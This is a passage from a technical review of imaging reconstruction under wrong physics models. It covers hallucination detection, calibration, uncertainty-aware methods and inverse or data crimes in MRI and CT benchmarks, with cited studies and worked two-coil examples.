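Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose a test of whether a sampler produces the right distribution. It uses the score, which is the direction in image space in which the log probability rises fastest, and its steepness. For Gaussian noise, the score at an image x is

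Aᵀ(y − Ax)/σ² + the score of the prior

and a diffusion model supplies an estimate of the second term. If the samples come from the intended distribution, certain averages that combine the score with smooth test functions are zero. The test statistic, score-KSD, measures the largest departure from zero over a large family of such functions. It needs no true image, but its values are only comparable within one imaging task.

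Qiu and colleagues found that some samplers, in a simulation with two groups of plausible answers, missed the less likely group altogether. In tests that included undersampled MRI and sparse-view CT, they also found that the more accurate method did not always produce the better distribution of answers.

Score-KSD cannot detect a wrong operator, because its target distribution contains that operator. A sampler centred on the ghost image, with the correct spread, would do well on the test. It would do better than a sampler centred on the true image, (100, 0), which does not fit the data under the assumed coil map.

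### Wrong prior or wrong physics?

Suppose a check does raise an alarm. The cause could be a faulty scanner or a patient unlike those in the training data. If the physics error Ex equals Ah for some image change h, then

y = Ax + Ex = A(x + h)

A faulty scanner imaging patient x can produce the same data y as a perfect scanner imaging a patient who looks like x + h. No statistic that uses only y can separate the two, so the choice depends on whether the fault or the unusual patient is more plausible. A large residual that remains when the best-fitting image is chosen from all possible images, without a prior, is better evidence of a mismatch, because it must come from an error in the assumed physics or the assumed noise.

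An alarm can come from wrong physics or a wrong prior. In experiments by Sprunck and colleagues, the score that identified a wrong blur also responded to a wrong prior in simulated single-coil MRI with correct physics. They reconstructed 50 brain and 50 knee scans with a diffusion prior trained on brains, and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 50 other brain scans.

| Score | Undersampling | Brain scans flagged | Knee scans flagged |
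|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of y⁺ | Fourfold | 6% | 94% |
| Prediction of y⁺ | Eightfold | 4% | 96% |
| Comparison of images | Fourfold | 4% | 100% |
| Comparison of images | Eightfold | 0% | 100% |

The prediction score is unaffected by differences in the null space, so Sprunck and colleagues added a score that compares images made from y⁻ with images made from y⁺. The noisier copy constrains the images less, so a wrong prior adds more false detail to them and the two sets look different. Here the brain prior often added brain folds to images of knees, but knees are an easy test. In a separate experiment with a prior trained on photographs of faces, the comparison score detected 87 percent of painted and sculpted faces under mild blur but only 60 percent under strong blur. Subtle differences between patient groups may be even harder to detect.

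Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, test a specific explanation for a mismatch rather than only detecting that one exists. Their method, PIVOT, trains a diffusion model on a family of priors in which a chosen feature becomes stronger as a setting *a* rises from 0 to 1, then estimates which values of *a* best explain one observation. Using real telescope data on the black hole M87*, they tested two features that the simulated training images might lack. The data favoured extra compact emission near the ring but were inconclusive about whether the ring was elliptical, because that change barely affects the telescope's measurements.

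Wang and Bouman warn that a high value of *a* does not prove that the feature is the only explanation. A badly chosen family can improve the fit while moving the prior further from the true image. PIVOT also treats the forward model as correct, so a calibration error that resembled the chosen feature would raise *a* too. Wang and Bouman did not test PIVOT on medical images, but a developer could use the same idea for a specific scanner fault by making the fault's size the unknown setting.

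A second scan of the same patient with different physics can sometimes separate the two causes. Reversing the MRI readout gradient reverses the displacement caused by an uneven main field. In the earlier air pocket example, tissue that appeared shifted 1.08 pixels one way would appear shifted 1.08 pixels the other way. A wrong prior would not be expected to produce this 2.16-pixel difference. The second scan takes extra time, and the patient may move between scans.

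### Hallucination maps

If the true image is known, software can locate the errors directly. Bhadra and colleagues divide them into two maps, with A⁺ as the pseudoinverse, leaving out any patterns that the scanner records too weakly to recover stably:

Measurement-space map: A⁺Ax̂ − A⁺y

Null-space map: (I − A⁺A)(x̂ − x)

The measurement-space map can be computed without the true image x. It shows where the reconstruction x̂ departs from what the data support under the assumed physics. The null-space map shows errors from the prior in the part of the image that the scanner could not measure. This map is set to zero wherever the reconstruction has no null-space content, so that a plain pseudoinverse image never counts as a hallucination.

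Bhadra and colleagues tested the null-space map on simulated single-coil MRI data at threefold undersampling, adding random phase errors to k-space to imitate a wrong model. The same false structure appeared in images from a U-Net, a total-variation method and an untrained network. It showed up in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, so they attributed it to the phase errors rather than to any of the priors. The U-Net, trained on adult brains, also produced false structures on children's scans from a different source, and these did appear in the null-space map.

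Of these checks, this one most directly separates wrong physics from a wrong prior, but the separation is incomplete. A network receives an image that already contains the physics error and may add false detail in the null space as a result.

The measurement-space map also misses errors that are consistent with the assumed physics. In the two-coil example, the ghost image equals A⁺y, so the map is zero. For the false lesion of brightness 10, the map shows only the 3.3 that the prior added and does not flag the other 6.7.

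Both maps require the system matrix A, which manufacturers may not release. For large 3D scans, A⁺ can be impractical to calculate exactly, but it can be approximated. The null-space map also requires the true image, so it is suited to simulations and well-characterised test objects rather than patients.

### Scanning images for local errors with sFRC

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, avoid the system matrix by comparing the reconstruction with a reference image. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though the paper gives their own views rather than FDA policy. The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation, and the method has four steps:

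1. Cut matching square patches from the reconstruction and the reference.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each patch and group the results into rings of equal spatial frequency.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two patches in each ring.
4. Find the frequency at which the correlation falls to a set level, and flag the patch if that frequency is at or below a cutoff.

If F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the correlation in a ring is

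Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² Σ|F₂|²)

where the asterisk means the complex conjugate and the sums cover the ring. A good patch agrees with the reference up to fine detail, so its correlation falls late. Small patches matter because a false vessel has little effect on the correlation of a whole image.

To set the cutoff, Kc and colleagues take patches with known hallucinations and find the frequency at which each patch's correlation curve falls to the set level. They place the cutoff just above the highest of these frequencies. For CT, they consulted a medical officer and marked three kinds of false structure in five images. This gave a cutoff of 0.35 cycles per millimetre, which they relaxed to 0.33, about 32 percent of the highest frequency the pixels could represent. For MRI, they adjusted the settings until the flagged patches overlapped with a map made by Bhadra and colleagues' method.

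The CT task was to restore images after a fourfold reduction in resolution, using two networks trained on smooth-looking images. The MRI task used four children's brain scans.

| Test | Method | Patches | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth images | SRGAN network | 12,032 | 451 (3.7%) |
| CT, smooth images | SR-WGAN network | 12,032 | 502 (4.2%) |
| CT, sharp images | SRGAN network | 12,032 | 787 (6.5%) |
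| CT, sharp images | SR-WGAN network | 12,032 | 901 (7.5%) |
| MRI, fully sampled | Inverse Fourier transform | 196 | 2 (1.0%) |
| MRI, threefold undersampling | Inverse Fourier transform | 196 | 60 (30.6%) |
| MRI, threefold undersampling | U-Net | 196 | 43 (21.9%) |
| MRI, threefold undersampling | Total variation | 196 | 42 (21.4%) |

Some of the flagged errors could matter to a doctor. In one CT image, the network made fat look like air. Radiologists look for air in the wrong place because it can be a sign of disease. In another image, the network turned one loop of bowel into two. A medical officer helped review the flagged MRI patches, and nearly all contained some anomaly, although certain uses might tolerate the loss of very small features.

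The percentages are not error rates. The two flagged patches in fully sampled MRI are probably false alarms caused by noise, but that 1 percent rate may not apply to images from a network. SR-WGAN had more patches flagged than SRGAN despite its higher PSNR, which Kc and colleagues say could mean more hallucinations or more false alarms. They did not measure sensitivity or specificity, which would require several readers to label many patches.

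sFRC also missed errors. In CT, it missed some false structures in one slice and flagged them only in a neighbouring one. In MRI, it missed the loss of the fornices, a pair of nerve bundles, in a total-variation image. The CT evidence is also limited, because the test set contained scans of only one patient and the five tuning images came from that set.

Whether sFRC flags anything can depend on its settings. Kc and colleagues also tested an unrolled network that reconstructed CT images from 36 views. sFRC flagged nothing with a cutoff of 0.33 and patches 64 pixels wide, but it flagged several areas with a cutoff of 0.50 and patches 48 pixels wide. In those areas, the medical officer confirmed bowel anomalies, false dark bands and blurred boundaries.

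sFRC does respond to wrong physics. When the team simulated CT projections over 360 degrees and reconstructed them as if they covered 350, it flagged most of the patches. It did the same for blur, noise and missing angles, so the flags do not identify the cause. Kc and colleagues recommend whole-image measures for such visible errors.

A small displacement can have the same effect. If a patch has equal detail in all directions, shifting it by a distance d reduces the ring correlation to one half at a frequency of about 0.24/d. With the CT settings, sFRC would therefore flag a patch shifted by about 0.7 mm relative to the reference, even if every structure in it were real. If the reference has the same shift, the correlation does not change and sFRC cannot detect the error.

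## Can reconstruction correct physics that it has wrong?

Reconstruction can often correct wrong physics if the error has a known form and some measurement distinguishes it from the anatomy. Software can measure the error beforehand, estimate it together with the image, or use a trained network to compensate for it. It can also leave the error uncorrected and give less weight to the data it affects most.

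### Calibrating first

Calibration works best with a known reference, such as the marker phantom that Luo and colleagues used to measure the gradient error on their MRI-Linac.

Coil sensitivity maps depend on the patient, so the scanner has to calibrate them during each examination (unless the method does without maps, as UEPS does). ESPIRiT, the conventional method, works as follows:

1. The scanner fully samples a block at the centre of k-space with every coil.
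2. The software slides a small window over the block and writes the readings inside it, from all the coils, as one row of a matrix.
3. All the coils record the same anatomy through smooth maps, so the rows combine a limited number of patterns. A singular value decomposition finds these patterns.
4. At each pixel, the software finds the relative coil sensitivities that agree with the patterns.

ESPIRiT needs no training images, but it needs enough calibration data. In *Eleven Primitives and Three Gates*, it achieved 85 to 95 percent of the possible improvement with at least 48 fully sampled lines. With 24 lines, its maps lowered the score by 9.29 decibels. Shangguan and Goyal obtained brain images averaging about 30.8 decibels with only eight lines, so these results do not establish a general threshold.

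Accurate coil sensitivity maps matter less when the scan is less undersampled. On real brain scans with four coils and twofold undersampling, *Eleven Primitives and Three Gates* found that errors of up to 40 percent in the maps lowered image quality by only 0.5 decibels, and ESPIRiT recovered the full loss. In simulations with eight coils and fourfold undersampling, errors of 3 to 5 percent lowered it by 1.75 to 7.14 decibels.

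If the error has only one or two unknowns, the software can try many values and keep the best. The same paper tested this in several kinds of imaging. In two public sets of real CT projections, misplacing the centre of rotation by up to 8 pixels reduced image quality by 9.4 and 8.0 decibels, and a search recovered the whole loss. For a shifted detector, a search over 51 positions recovered 98 percent of the loss at 2 pixels but 40 percent at 20 pixels, because the larger shift pushed some of the data off the edge. For a spectral camera with five wrong parameters, correction recovered only 22 to 46 percent of the loss.

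For these searches, the researchers added most of the errors in software and then searched over the same type of error, an advantage that a hospital would not have. An unexpected fault, such as a detector that drifts nonlinearly, would remain uncorrected. The lead author also works for the company that develops the calibration platform.

A search also needs a way to decide which value is best, such as scanning a known object. Without one, the software might choose the value with the smallest residual, but this can fail when the data are incomplete. In the same paper, the researchers shifted the assumed mask of a camera that compresses several video frames into one exposure. A shift of up to one pixel raised the ordinary residual by at most 12 percent, because the reconstruction adapted to the wrong mask. When they checked the same images against the correct mask, the residual was 44 to 462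 times as large as before.

Choosing the value with the highest PSNR requires a reference image, and even researchers may lack an independent one. The ultrasound test in *Eleven Primitives and Three Gates* used the image made with a sound speed of 1,540 m/s as its reference. Its search returned 1,538 m/s for all five datasets, which included phantoms and a living person's neck. If the 51 candidate speeds were evenly spaced between 1,400 and 1,700 m/s, 1,538 was the closest to 1,540. A search for the best match to the reference would return this value whatever the true speed in the tissue, so the result is not evidence that the method can measure sound speed.

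### Estimating the geometry with the image

Haouchat and colleagues skip the separate calibration and estimate the CT geometry from the patient or sample scan itself. They look for the image x and geometry Θ that minimise

‖y − A_Θ x‖²

where Θ contains the position and direction of every ray. The software starts from the geometry in the scanner's specification and adjusts both unknowns by gradient descent.

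To do this, it needs to know how a reading changes when a ray moves. If a ray has position s and direction θ, its reading is the integral of the image f along the line s + tθ. The derivative with respect to position is

∫ ∇f(s + tθ) dt

which adds up the slope of the image along the ray. For a change in direction, the slope at each point is also multiplied by t, because tilting a ray moves its far end the most. Computing each of these derivatives took about 1.07 times as long as computing the reading.

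With square pixels, the image is flat inside each pixel and jumps at its edges. As a result, small changes in the geometry often left the residual unchanged in the team's parallel-beam test, and the search stalled. The team instead built the image from overlapping smooth curves called B-splines, which reduced the final geometry error from 0.048 to 0.021.

They tested the method on four real scans with different faults:

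| Sample | Unknown geometry | Number of unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Sand | Centre of rotation | 2 |
| Walnut | X-ray source position in each view | 3,600 |
| Bone | Angle of each view | 361 |
| Battery particle | Detector position in each view | 360 |

In all four scans, the method removed visible misalignment artefacts and fitted the data better than a reconstruction with the nominal geometry. None of the scans had an independent reference image. A better fit is usually weak evidence that a correction is right, because extra unknowns never make the best possible fit worse. However, the sand scan had about 472 million readings and only two geometric unknowns, which could hardly have improved the fit by matching noise. They could still have partly compensated for another error in the physics.

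### When image and physics cannot be told apart

In the battery scan, the method can recover the particle's shape but not its position, however much data it has. The rays are parallel, so moving the particle sideways shifts its shadow by an amount that follows a sine wave as the scan turns. If the detector can have a different offset in every view, a detector that moved along the same sine wave would produce exactly the same data. Not knowing the position is harmless for a battery particle, but it would matter for a tumour that a radiotherapist wants to target.

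In the two-coil example, the ambiguity affects the content of the image. The readings are 100 and 55. Treating coil 2's sensitivity to the left pixel as an unknown c gives

a + 0.5b = 100

ca + b = 55

There are now three unknowns and two equations, so every value of c gives an exact fit. With c = 0.55 the image is (100, 0), and with c = 0.5 it is (96.7, 6.7). A rule against negative brightness excludes c = 0.6, which would make the right pixel negative, but it allows the other two. If c is 0.55, the patient is healthy and the scanner's map is faulty. If c is 0.5, the map is correct and the patient has something in the right pixel. A method that favors empty pixels will return 0.55 in both cases, so it will correct the map in the first and erase a real structure in the second.

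A third coil can determine b and c if its own map is correct. It has a sensitivity of 0.8 to both pixels and reads 80 for the healthy patient, so a + b = 100. Combined with coil 1's reading, this gives b = 0 and c = 0.55.

Estimating c makes the image noisier. Some value of c will fit any reading from coil 2, so that reading no longer helps to determine the image. With noise of size 1, the noise in the right pixel rises from 1.5 to 3.2. Estimating c is therefore worthwhile only if the map is wrong by more than about 0.023.

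The T1 example has the same kind of ambiguity, which is why it needs a separate measurement of the transmit field.

### Letting a network describe the error

Networks can also learn to tolerate errors. Gossard and Weiss trained networks on a family of forward models instead of one, and found that this reduced image quality only slightly. Their networks avoid a training mismatch when the forward model changes, but they still need the correct model, which must be supplied or found by a search.

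A network can instead train on examples in which the forward model it receives is wrong, but it can then correct only the kinds of error that those examples include. Guan and colleagues used such a network as a baseline. For deblurring, each training photograph had its own blur and its own inaccurate description of that blur. An unrolled network trained this way reached 34.38 decibels, compared with 24.00 for a network that ignored the forward model.

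Guan and colleagues' own method gives the repair of the physics to a separate network. They write the data as

y = Ax + f(x) + noise

where A is the inaccurate forward model and f is a small network that represents the missing physics. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Adjust a working image z so that Az + f(z) fits the data and z stays close to the current image x.
2. Adjust the weights of f to explain the remaining residual, with a penalty of τ‖f(z)‖² on the size of the correction.
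3. Move x towards z, then use a trained network to make the result more plausible.

The network f starts with random weights, and the software fits it to each scan separately, so the method needs no examples of the scanner's error beyond the image pairs used to train the third step. The table gives PSNRs in decibels.

| Task | Trained on wrong models | With f, 5 iterations | With f, run until stable |
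|---|---|---|---|
| Deblurring faces | 34.38 | 36.62 | 37.81 |
| Sharpening seismic data | 24.79 | 27.27 | 28.24 |
| Removing fog from street scenes | 29.65 | 31.11 | 32.15 |

The gains are consistent, but none of the tests used medical data. The correction also adds computing time. Deblurring a batch of 32 photographs took 80 milliseconds with the baseline, 253 with the five-iteration version and 2,220 with the version that ran until it was stable.

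The main danger is that the correction f can account for signal that comes from real anatomy. In the two-coil example, the true image, (100, 0), fits the data with a correction of (0, 5). The ghost image fits with no correction, so the penalty on f favours the ghost. Only the prior can favour an empty pixel, and it would do so just as strongly if the structure in that pixel were real. The reconstruction would then treat signal from a patient's lesion as a scanner fault.

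More generally, a correction can absorb an image change h if it can produce the data change Ah. A single unknown rotation centre can produce only a narrow range of data changes, few of which resemble the change a lesion would cause. A network that can add almost anything to the data can absorb almost any image change, including a lesion. Guan and colleagues prove that their objective keeps falling towards a limit, assuming that the prior is convex and the software solves each step exactly. The proof does not show that f ends up equal to the real error in the physics.

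### Learning the correction from other scans

An alternative is to learn the correction in advance from examples of the assumed model's errors. In 2021, Sebastian Lunz and colleagues studied networks that turn the approximate prediction Ax into the accurate one. Training requires many approximate predictions, each paired with either the output of a slow, accurate simulator or a measurement of a known object.

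They found that correcting the prediction is not enough. Suppose that F is a perfect correction, so F(Ax) equals the real data. The data-consistency step then becomes

x + ηAᵀF′ᵀ(y − F(Ax))

where F′ is the derivative of F. The last operation is still Aᵀ, so the step can only change image patterns that the approximate model detects. If the assumed coil map has a sensitivity of zero at some pixel, for instance, this step can never change that pixel, even if the real coils receive a strong signal from it. Lunz and colleagues therefore trained a second network to correct Aᵀ. They tested the approach on photoacoustic imaging with detectors on only part of the surface.

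The correction also has to work on images that don't resemble any real patient's, because an iterative method applies it to every intermediate image, including the blurry early ones. Guan and colleagues note that training such a correction takes a lot of data, which is one reason they prefer a correction fitted to each scan.

Another approach from 2021 keeps the old network and adapts it to a changed scanner. Davis Gilton and colleagues proposed two ways to do this without new reference images. If R is a network trained for the old forward model A₀, and A₁ is the new model, the software can look for the image that minimises

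‖y − A₁x‖² + λ‖x − R(A₀x)‖²

The first term fits the new data. The second uses the old network, R, as a prior, because R should closely reproduce a plausible image from the old scanner's data for that image. The other method fine-tunes R's weights until its output reproduces the new data under A₁, and penalizes large changes from the original weights.

Both methods address a training mismatch, but neither by itself reveals an error in A₁. If a hospital fine-tuned a network on the two-coil scan with the faulty map, the ghost image would have a squared residual of zero and the true image would have one of 25. Fine-tuning would therefore train the network to produce the ghost, and repeating it on more patients would reinforce the error.

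Training on known objects avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained their optical network this way, and it recovered from wrong detector positions. However, the correction lasts only until the instrument changes.

### Allowing for an error without correcting it

A method can also use the likely size of an error without knowing its value. Shangguan and Goyal write the data as

y = A(x, ψ) + e

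where ψ contains the uncertain parameters of the scanner, such as coil sensitivities, and e is noise with covariance Σ_e. Calibration gives ψ an average value μ and a covariance Σ_ψ. For small errors, the prediction changes roughly in proportion to the parameters:

A(x, ψ) ≈ A(x, μ) + J(ψ − μ)

The matrix J gives the change in each reading per unit change in each parameter. The residual of the true image is therefore J(ψ − μ) + e. If the parameter errors and the noise are independent, their covariances add up:

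S = Σ_e + JΣ_ψJᵀ

The method then replaces the usual squared residual with the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with covariance S:

½dᵀS⁻¹d + ½ log det S

where d is the residual y − A(x, μ). A large residual counts for less if an error in ψ could have produced it, and counts in full if no such error could. This is more selective than a data weight that falls during the reconstruction. The log-determinant term matters because J depends on the image, so without it the software could reduce the penalty by choosing an image that makes S large.

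The idea is older than diffusion models. Shangguan and Goyal build on Jari Kaipio and Erkki Somersalo's Bayesian approximation-error method, which treats the error in the forward model as extra Gaussian noise. Earlier work on optical tomography estimated the average and covariance of that noise from sample images, then kept them fixed during reconstruction. Shangguan and Goyal recompute S for each candidate image. In one deblurring test, this raised the PSNR from 26.94 to 27.48 decibels, while a fixed S raised it to 26.96.

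In the two-coil example, suppose the software allows for an error of about 0.05 in coil 2's sensitivity to the left pixel. That pixel has a brightness of 100, so the error could change coil 2's reading by about 5. Combined with noise of size 1, this raises the variance of the reading from 1 to 26. With no prior, the best image is still close to (96.7, 6.7), because two readings are just enough to determine two pixels, whatever the variance of each reading. But the uncertainty in the right pixel grows from 1.5 to 6.8. With the lesion prior from the earlier example, the probability of a lesion falls from 99 percent to about 7 percent, so the method would no longer present the ghost as a lesion.

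### Results on scans and on photographs

The gains in medical imaging are much smaller than those on photographs. For MRI, Shangguan and Goyal used 50 brain scans from fastMRI. They estimated the uncertainty of the coil maps by adding noise to the calibration lines and rerunning ESPIRiT, 32 times for each scan. Average PSNR rose by 0.013 decibels, a reduction of about 0.3 percent in squared error. The improvement appeared in 47 of the 50 scans, so it is probably real, but it is too small for a radiologist to notice.

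The size of the gain suggests calibration noise was a minor source of error in these scans. The result does not show that coil map errors are harmless, because the 32 repetitions represent only the effect of random noise on the calibration. They do not include movement after the calibration or a fault that affects every repetition in the same way.

The CT test used the synchrotron scans of rock from DM4CT, with 60 views. The uncertain parameters were the detector's response with the beam on and no sample, and its response with the beam off. The team estimated both from 20 calibration frames of each type. An error in one detector element repeats in every view, so S links the readings from that element across all 60 views. PSNR rose by 0.20 decibels, which means squared error fell by about 4.6 percent. The gain was the same when the standard method also used the average calibration frames,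 so it came from S rather than better calibration. All 50 test images improved, but they were slices of one rock from one scan.

For ultrasound, the uncertain parameter was the speed of sound, with a typical error of 27 m/s estimated from nine earlier phantom scans. On a phantom with regions of different brightness, the contrast-to-noise ratio rose from 9.9 to 12.4 decibels, averaged over 12 runs on the same recording. This is the largest of the three gains, but the ratio measures only how well a region stands out from its surroundings, and smoothing the speckle around the region would also raise it. The method also keeps 1,540 m/s as its central assumption, so it would not correct the depth of a displaced structure.

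On motion-blurred photographs of faces, the gains depended strongly on the diffusion sampler. The table gives PSNRs in decibels.

| Sampler | Assumes average blur | Allows for uncertainty | Knows the true blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPS | 17.68 | 28.84 | 30.65 |
| PnP-DM | 17.04 | 26.54 | 27.65 |
| DiffPIR | 11.44 | 14.55 | 30.90 |

DAPS and PnP-DM came within 2 decibels of the result with the true blur, while DiffPIR remained more than 16 decibels short. Two existing methods that estimate the blur together with the image scored 22.12 and 22.76 decibels on the same photographs. Allowing for an error can therefore work better than trying to estimate it, at least when the likely errors are known in advance. Here they were known very well, because the team calculated the average and covariance from 131,072 blurs made by the same generator as the test blurs.

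A real scanner's faults are rarely documented in such detail. The photographs also had a much larger initial mismatch than the MRI scans, so they had far more room to improve. The photograph results are good evidence that the method works when the error is large and its statistics are known, but they are a poor guide to how much a hospital scan would improve.

### When the uncertainty is misjudged

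The three-coil version of the example shows the effect of assuming too much or too little uncertainty. The table gives the typical error in the right pixel, including noise and bias, when the true image is (100, 0) and the noise has size 1.

| True error in the map | Trust the map | Estimate c with the image | Allow for 0.05 | Allow for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
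| 0.10 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

If the software assumes too little uncertainty in the map, it does only slightly better than if it had treated the map as exact. If it assumes too much, it discards good data, and the error nearly doubles when the map is correct.

Shangguan and Goyal derive a limit for a simplified linear model with one uncertain parameter. If the software assumes a variance c for that parameter, allowing for uncertainty reduces the average squared error whenever the parameter's true mean squared error is more than

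c/(2 + λ)

Here λ is positive and grows with c and with the parameter's effect on the data. The method therefore helps on average as long as the assumed variance is at most twice the true mean squared error, which allows the typical error to be overestimated by up to about 41 percent. It can also help with a larger overestimate if the parameter strongly affects the data. With an underestimate, the method still helps, but less than it would with the correct value.

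Their experiments agree with this for modest errors. In Gaussian deblurring with PnP-DM, they changed either the assumed average blur or the scale of the covariance by up to about 20 percent. PSNR stayed between 27.41 and 27.48 decibels, compared with 26.94 for the standard method with the correct average. They report these tests only for deblurring and did not try a different population of motion blurs. S would not account for a fault that is missing from ψ, such as patient movement in a model that covers only calibration noise.

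Overestimating the map's error can also hide disease. If the map in the two-coil scan is correct and the patient has a lesion of brightness 10, the true image is (95, 10). Software that assumes the map is correct would find the lesion with near certainty. Software that allows for an error of 0.05 would give the lesion a probability of about 14 percent, and would probably show an empty pixel.

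## Why can a method pass its tests and fail on a scanner?

A test cannot reveal physics mismatch if its data are simulated with the same forward model that the reconstruction uses. Tests on real scans can also miss the mismatch, because the reference image often has the same errors as the image under test. Even when an error appears in the comparison, the usual scores hardly change if it affects only a small lesion.

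### The inverse crime

In the two-coil example, coil 2 had a sensitivity of 0.55 to the left pixel, and the software assumed 0.5. A developer who simulated test data from the software's own map would get readings of 100 and 50 instead of 100 and 55. Least squares would return the correct image, (100, 0), and the ghost would not appear until the method was used on the real scanner. Because the simulation and the reconstruction use the same map, E is zero in the test, and so is the bias A⁺Ex for every patient.

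Researchers call testing a method on data simulated with its own model an inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) traces the term to a standard work on inverse scattering, which requires data from a solver with "no connection to the inverse solver". *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to imaging the body's electrical conductivity, recommends simulating the data with an independent forward model, or at least on a much finer mesh that does not simply subdivide the reconstruction mesh. Otherwise the edges of the simulated object may line up with the reconstruction's pixels, which makes the task too easy.

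However, a finer mesh does not change the physics. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a paper on non-medical wave imaging, trained a network on data from an eighth-order numerical scheme and tested it on data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes. All three schemes solve the same equation, with different accuracy. A test like this covers numerical error but would miss a wrong coil map.

Researchers disagree about whether a purely learned method can commit an inverse crime. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) used the same CT model to make its training and test data, but argues that this was not an inverse crime because the algorithm used only the training pairs, never the model itself. It also argues that in practice one device might produce both sets of data. The argument is a good one if the training data come from the scanner in use, but not if they come from a simulator, because the network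 then learns to invert the simulator.

Some researchers acknowledge this limitation. *Unsupervised Deep Learning for Inverse Problems in Computed Tomography* (2025) describes its simulated benchmark as a best case with the characteristics of an inverse crime, and also includes a test on real measurements.

### Finished images used as raw data

Raw k-space is scarce, so researchers often download finished MRI images from public databases and apply a Fourier transform to make artificial k-space. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) measured how much this can inflate a method's test results. They took raw knee scans from fastMRI, processed them in two common ways, and trained and tested three methods on each version.

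The first kind of processing was zero padding, which many scanners use to enlarge an image by surrounding the measured k-space with zeros. They then combine the coil images into a magnitude image, which has no phase. K-space computed from that image is larger than the original, with the real measurements concentrated in the centre. Undersampling patterns usually sample the centre most densely, so they keep more of the real data than the stated acceleration implies. With twofold padding, a nominal sixfold acceleration was really 4.1-fold with one pattern and 2.6-fold with another.

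The second was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, leaving a simpler image to recover. The table shows how much lower each method's normalized root-mean-square error was than on data without that processing.

| Method | Twofold zero padding | Heavy JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 26–34% | 39–67% |
| Dictionary learning | 37–42% | 15–36% |
| MoDL, an unrolled network | 38–41% | 36–44% |

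A 42 percent fall in error raises PSNR by about 4.7 decibels. The abstract gives 48 percent as the largest artificial improvement, but the results include one of 67 percent. The JPEG images looked worse as compression increased, yet their scores improved because the reference images had been compressed the same way.

Training on zero-padded data also did harm. When Shimron and colleagues applied the trained network to unpadded data, its performance fell by 47 percent, and some details around the meniscus were barely visible.

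All of these experiments, including the baseline versions without padding or compression, used single-coil magnitude images. The k-space of a magnitude image is symmetric, so about half of it is enough to recover the whole image. Even the baseline was therefore easier than a real scan, and it used no coil maps that could be wrong.

Practice has partly changed since then. *Phase-map synthesis from magnitude-only MR images using conditional score-based diffusion models* (2026) still makes k-space from magnitude images, but it generates the missing phase with a diffusion model and tests the resulting networks on real k-space. *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* (2026) also makes k-space from stored images, but as a control it compares real and artificial k-space from the same fastMRI breast scans. *MosaicMRI* (2026) provides a new collection of raw musculoskeletal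 scans.

These are individual examples, and nobody seems to have counted how many studies still use processed data inappropriately. The closest figures come from *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review. It classed 34 of the 109 studies that named a public dataset as using a benchmark with raw k-space. Some of the others concerned denoising or super-resolution, which can legitimately start from finished images.

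Public k-space may not be entirely raw either. Hospital scanners routinely skip some k-space lines and fill them in by parallel imaging, which estimates them from the differences between coils. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, report signs of such filling in a popular public dataset. If a test deletes exactly the lines that the scanner never measured, parallel imaging can reproduce the scanner's estimates and score almost perfectly, even if those estimates are wrong. The effect was subtle in their simulation of a less extreme case. Their theory covers linear methods and does not yet extend to neural networks.

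### Deleting data is not the same as scanning faster

Most tests use retrospective undersampling, in which researchers make a complete scan and then delete part of its k-space. In a prospectively accelerated scan, the scanner skips those measurements. Yu, Hilbert and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and Generalizability of Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Methods for Undersampled MRI*, compared the two at fivefold acceleration. They scanned a water-filled phantom and an assortment of fruit and vegetables, once completely and once with acceleration. The table gives PSNRs in decibels, with the complete scan as the reference.

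| Method | Phantom, data deleted | Phantom, faster scan | Fruit, data deleted | Fruit, faster scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 16.82 | 13.54 | 39.30 | 33.40 |
| Compressed sensing | 20.62 | 16.00 | 38.88 | 33.59 |
| DeepDecoder, an untrained network | 23.44 | 18.67 | 38.25 | 33.65 |
| SSDU, an unrolled network | 21.95 | 17.79 | 39.49 | 33.88 |

Every method lost between 3.3 and 5.9 decibels, including least squares, which has no learned prior, so learning cannot be the main cause. The faster scans also produced spatial distortions and local changes in contrast that did not appear when the researchers deleted data from a complete scan. Yu and colleagues suggest that the two scans switched their gradients in different patterns. Some of the loss may also be noise. The data left after deletion have the same noise as the reference, whereas a second scan has its own. *A Probabilistic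 Bayesian Approach to Recover R2\* map and Phase Images* (2021) gives this difference as a reason for larger errors in its own accelerated scans.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods ranked the same on the faster scans as in the retrospective tests, so retrospective tests can still show which method is better. Their PSNRs support this for the phantom but not for the fruit, where second-placed least squares and last-placed DeepDecoder swapped places. The retrospective test did not predict the order on the faster fruit scan, though that order matters little because the four methods were within half a decibel of each other.

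Skipping lines can also change the signal itself. *Learned RESESOP for solving inverse problems with inexact forward operator* (2024) points out that MRI reconstruction typically uses the Fourier transform, although the Bloch equations, which describe how magnetization changes over time, are more accurate. Suppose a scan inverts the magnetization, waits one second, and then reads 100 lines at intervals of 10 ms. In tissue with a T1 of one second, the signal has recovered to about 72 percent of its maximum when the scanner reads line 96. A fivefold accelerated scan reaches the same line after only 19 intervals, when the signal is at 39 percent. Simulating this acceleration by deleting lines from the complete scan would keep the signal at 72 percent. This calculation ignores the readout pulses, which disturb the magnetization further.

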